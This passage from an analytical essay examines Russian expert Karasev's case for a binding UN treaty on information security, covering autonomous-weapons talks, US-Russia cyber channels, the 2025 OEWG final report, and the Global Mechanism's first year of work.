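Lumiste argues that Russia's use of cyber operations in its war against Ukraine makes its calls for a treaty sound insincere. She suspects that Russia wants to bind its adversaries without feeling bound itself. Weber calls the concept's language on territorial integrity and non-interference "pure hypocrisy". Neither examines a particular operation, so both rely on Russia's general record.

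Russia usually answers accusations by demanding "undisputable technical facts". In a 2022 article about escalation between states, Karasev wrote that Russian doctrine does not set offensive operations in the information space as a task. He last revised the article on 31 May, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not discuss cyber operations in the war, which is a serious omission given the article's subject.

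The charge of hypocrisy bears on the value of a treaty, not on the soundness of Karasev's argument. Other governments will give up little in return for a promise from a state they believe is already breaking the rules, unless they can check that it complies.

### The contrast with autonomous weapons

The UN has also held talks since 2014 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2020 Karasev called it "a significant step backward" that several leading states had refused to negotiate a binding ban on developing and producing them. He named the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia.

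Karasev quotes Russia's reasons for its position on autonomous weapons, which included the lack of working examples and of agreed definitions. On ICTs, however, he treats missing definitions as a reason to negotiate binding rules. Russia's position on autonomous weapons had not softened by November 2023, when, Lumiste records, it voted against a General Assembly draft on them and opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. She also notes that Russia has considered existing humanitarian law sufficient for these weapons. Western states make much the same argument about ICTs.

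Karasev is more consistent than his government because he favours binding rules in both fields, so he is probably not just repeating official policy. His criticism of Russia is mild, though. He lists it among five countries, reports its reasons without answering them, and does not mention that it took the opposite position on ICTs. He regretted a Russian decision in print, but his support for binding rules on ICTs has never required him to oppose his government, which already wants a treaty there.

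## What route to binding rules did he expect, and what has happened since?

Karasev made separate proposals in 2020, 2022 and 2025 but never set out a complete plan for reaching binding rules. Several depended on cooperation between Russia and the United States, which broke down in 2022. The UN talks continued and now have a permanent forum, but its members have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

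### Like-minded groups first

In 2020 Karasev expected little from the UN in the near term. He noted that many people thought progress was feasible only in regional formats. He concluded that new "rules of the road" between rivals might become possible only after like-minded groups had defined their own. He did not explain why agreement within these groups would help rivals agree. A group that has settled its terms can negotiate as a bloc, but it may also be less willing to compromise.

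An agreement that Karasev cited in 2022 suggests that the second effect is real. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that includes Russia and China, concluded this agreement on international information security in June 2009. They defined "information war" to include mass psychological pressure on a population as well as damage to computer systems, and Western governments disagreed with including psychological pressure. This like-minded group had its rules eleven years before Karasev made his forecast, but no comparable agreement with the United States had followed.

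Like-minded states now also act as caucuses inside the UN talks. Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025) records statements from two of these groups at the start of the OEWG's last session in July 2025. Nicaragua, speaking for a group that included Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, called for legally binding agreements. The European Union, speaking for 37 states, did not want a report that "prioritises new discussions on new norms and obligations" over carrying out existing commitments.

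Russia has also continued bilateral talks with non-Western governments. According to NAIIS, the Russian Foreign Ministry held consultations on information security with Indonesia in May 2026, and a NAIIS representative took part.

### Russia, the United States and nuclear command systems

In the same 2020 article, Karasev pointed to a shorter path. The American and Russian presidents had issued a joint statement on confidence-building in June 2013 despite the lack of multilateral agreements and common terminology. Under the statement, the two countries' computer emergency response teams were to exchange technical information. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which normally handle arms control notifications, could pass on urgent messages about ICT incidents, and senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin were to have a direct line.

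This precedent fits poorly with his sequence, because the presidents did not wait for like-minded groups to act first. It is also a precedent for communication, not binding rules. Karasev put off discussing how well the two sides had carried it out.

He wanted bilateral work to give priority to third-party threats to nuclear command systems and missile defence. These included ordinary cyberattacks and "cyber-cognitive" ones, in which an attacker feeds false data to an operator or an artificial intelligence system to make them misjudge the situation. This was a sensible choice because neither government wants a terrorist group or a third country to start a nuclear war between them, and they can discuss the danger without admitting wrongdoing. But each side would be reluctant to describe its weak points to the state best able to exploit them. An agreement to consult before reacting would avoid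 much of that problem.

The consultative group that Biden and Putin announced in 2021 was the obvious place for such work, but it lasted less than a year. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel.

Karasev was still revising his second article in May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine and Khramov's announcement. He wrote of an acute lack of trust and, in the English abstract, of a "new political reality". Yet he also described Russia and the United States as ready to take steps towards a framework on cyber conflicts. That description of their relations was out of date by then.

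### The clause on future binding obligations

Under the 2021 joint resolution, states might develop additional binding obligations in future if necessary. In 2022, Karasev thought the need was already obvious.

The clause gave Karasev little support. States had acknowledged that new binding rules were possible but left open whether they would ever be needed. A government that considered existing law sufficient could support the clause and still conclude that new rules were not yet needed, which is probably why Washington could accept it.

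The cooperation behind the resolution was also short-lived. In December 2022 the General Assembly again voted on rival texts, as Mráz and Filipová (2026) recount in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*. France's text proposed a permanent "Programme of Action", which its supporters wanted mainly to carry out existing norms. It passed by 156 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. Russia's text called on states to work out all such proposals by consensus inside the OEWG, and passed by 112 to 52, with 8 abstentions. At least 75 states must have voted for both, so a large part of the membership again declined to choose a side, as in 2018.

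This time the result was a single permanent forum. The OEWG had agreed on its outline by 2023, and over the next two years the group's members combined features of both proposals.

States made no such progress towards a treaty. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which the group adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025, states reaffirmed the eleven norms as "voluntary, non-binding" and recognised that they could develop more norms over time, but did not commit to negotiating binding ones. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Cuba said it hoped for progress on legally binding obligations in the next stage.

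Supporters of existing law were dissatisfied too. Australia regretted that the paragraph on international law left out human rights law, and that negotiators had deleted a reference to a Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution on ICTs. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called international law arguably the most divisive issue of the process. Each camp had kept the other's preferred language out, so the final report contains little about law of any kind.

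### Shared threats and a directory of contacts

In 2022, Karasev proposed that states first reach a common understanding of cyber threats to military and strategic stability and then create mechanisms to prevent incidents in that field.

The OEWG made some progress on threats. In its final report, states agreed that a number of governments were developing ICT capabilities for military purposes and that ICTs had already been used in conflicts in different regions. They also expressed concern about undersea cables, satellite communications and industrial control systems. These subjects are broader and more civilian than the one Karasev put first. Nuclear powers are unlikely to discuss their command systems in detail in a forum of 193 states.

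The negotiators had agreed on the threats but found it harder to agree on a rule to address them. A draft of the report referred to promoting the use of ICTs for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The United States objected that states were already using ICTs in armed conflict and should therefore commit themselves to humanitarian law, and Canada and Australia also opposed the phrase. The adopted text omits the word "exclusively". This supports Karasev's view that states differ less about the dangers than about what to do about them.

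The main result on preventing incidents is a global directory of points of contact. Each participating government names diplomatic and technical officials whom others can reach when an incident occurs. More than 115 states had joined by July 2025, according to the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. In March 2025 the OEWG's chair held four days of simulation exercises for officials to practise using it. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count the directory among the group's most concrete achievements.

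The directory resembles the 2013 hotlines but is open to all states. In the invented blackout described earlier, officials in A could use it to ask B about the hijacked servers before accusing anyone. They could not force B to answer, but even a quick denial with some technical detail might help in the first hours of a crisis.

The directory is awkward for Karasev's argument because it reduces the risk of misunderstanding and states set it up without a treaty. It does not directly contradict his 2025 claim, since it is a confidence-building measure and not one of the eleven norms, but it does show that voluntary cooperation can produce something useful.

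### The pledge against cyber first strikes

While states worked on threats and incidents, Karasev wanted them to reconsider Vladimir Putin's September 2020 proposal for a global agreement not to strike first with ICTs. Karasev compared it to a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. States have not adopted such an agreement.

Putin had offered it as a political commitment, so its legal status would have been much the same as that of the norms Karasev calls "soft law". Karasev does not discuss this.

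The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but an intruder may sit in a foreign network for months without doing any damage. Karasev cites a 2019 press report that American agencies had penetrated Russia's power grid. If such an intrusion counts as a strike, several governments would probably have broken the pledge as soon as they made it, and if it does not, the pledge would not cover the conduct he complains about. A false-flag attack would be especially dangerous because the victim would believe that its rival had broken the pledge.

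Russia was also in a poor position to promote the idea by the time the article appeared. On 10 May 2022, three weeks before Karasev finished his revisions, the United States, Britain and the European Union accused Russia of attacking the network of the satellite company Viasat as the invasion of Ukraine began. Russia routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks. Governments that believed the accusation had little reason to trust a Russian promise, and Karasev suggested no way to check whether such a promise was being kept.

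### A separate subgroup for international law

By February 2025 the OEWG was deciding how to organise its successor. According to NAIIS, Karasev told the chair that separate working subgroups could discuss international law, and that they should also discuss states' initiatives for a "comprehensive understanding" of international information security. Those initiatives presumably included Russia's concept for a convention. He had made a similar suggestion in 2017, when he proposed a separate group of lawyers.

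His 2025 proposal matched official policy. Mráz and Filipová list Russia, China and Singapore among the states that, at the December 2024 session, favoured a group for each main topic. France, Canada, Germany and others preferred groups built around practical problems, each of which would discuss norms, law and assistance together. Egypt and Switzerland wanted both practical groups and a legal one.

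The OEWG settled on two "dedicated thematic groups" for the Global Mechanism, one on specific challenges in ICT security and the other on capacity-building, with neither devoted to international law.

Many states outside Russia's camp were disappointed by the omission of a legal group. In statements collected by the United Nations, Egypt called the omission "very alarming" and asked the Mechanism's future chair to hold a round table on the subject. Brazil said that a legal group would have been a good place to take the discussions further. Karasev's idea of a legal group thus had wider appeal than his case for a treaty.

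But these states did not all want the group for the same purpose. Brazil especially regretted how little the report contained on humanitarian law, while Cuba warned against any attempt to "force the notion" that this law applies to cyberspace. A legal subgroup would have given them more time for the 2017 argument without removing its cause, though it might have kept that argument away from the practical work.

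### NGOs and the knowledge base

Karasev's other proposal to the chair in 2025 was an open online knowledge base of existing and new findings by non-governmental organisations on the thematic groups' subjects. The proposal was modest, would cost little, and required no state to change its position.

Something like what Karasev described partly exists. Mráz and Filipová note that UNODA, as the Mechanism's secretariat, was to create an online portal, and NAIIS has posted a position paper on the Mechanism's website. This is less than he described, because readers would still have to search the submitted papers and compare the relevant findings themselves.

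Getting into the meetings is harder. States kept the rule that any one of them can object to an organisation's accreditation, though they added consultations by the chair and provisions to make objections more transparent. At the July 2026 plenary, a speaker for the UN's children and youth constituency said that states had objected to more than 60 bodies without giving reasons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Fourteen accredited organisations had asked to speak. An open knowledge base could give the excluded bodies another way to contribute if it accepted their work.

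NAIIS (2026) reported that the secretariat had approved its application on 1 June, and said it planned to promote the concept of a UN convention. The association is less keen on a larger role for NGOs in general. When the Mechanism's chair said that she wanted NGOs to take part in the thematic groups' work, NAIIS called her position "debatable". It did not attribute that comment to Karasev.

### The Global Mechanism's first year

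The Mechanism first met in March 2026 to organise its work. Egriselda López of El Salvador became chair, but Russia disputed how UNODA had handled her nomination, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the session ended without agreement on the agenda for later plenaries or on who should lead the thematic groups.

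Russia, with Iran's support, also insisted on consensus in every aspect of the thematic groups' work, including their agendas and recommendations, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). Consensus lets Russia block decisions it dislikes, but it also lets the United States or any other opponent of a treaty block Russia's main goal. Russia avoided that obstacle in 2019, when the General Assembly voted by majority to start negotiating the convention against cybercrime. The Assembly could do the same for information security, but Russia's rivals might then stay out of the treaty.

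The first substantive plenary followed on 20–24 July. According to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the Russian delegation stressed binding agreements and improvements to the directory of contacts, and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices for developing countries. In the session for NGOs, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, the Foreign Ministry's university, argued that universal binding agreements would bring more lasting results than voluntary norms. The British institute Chatham House thought the priority for now was to put the existing framework into practice.

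At an online meeting three days before the plenary, an unnamed representative of NAIIS had said that the Mechanism's most important function was to help states move towards additional binding obligations. The representative added that such obligations could help protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious software. The first point is close to Karasev's position, but no comment by him on the Mechanism in its final form has been found.

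UNODA's calendar lists the thematic groups' meetings for 7–11 December 2026. Neither group is devoted to international law, so supporters of a treaty will have to raise it under the heading of specific security challenges or wait for the next plenary.
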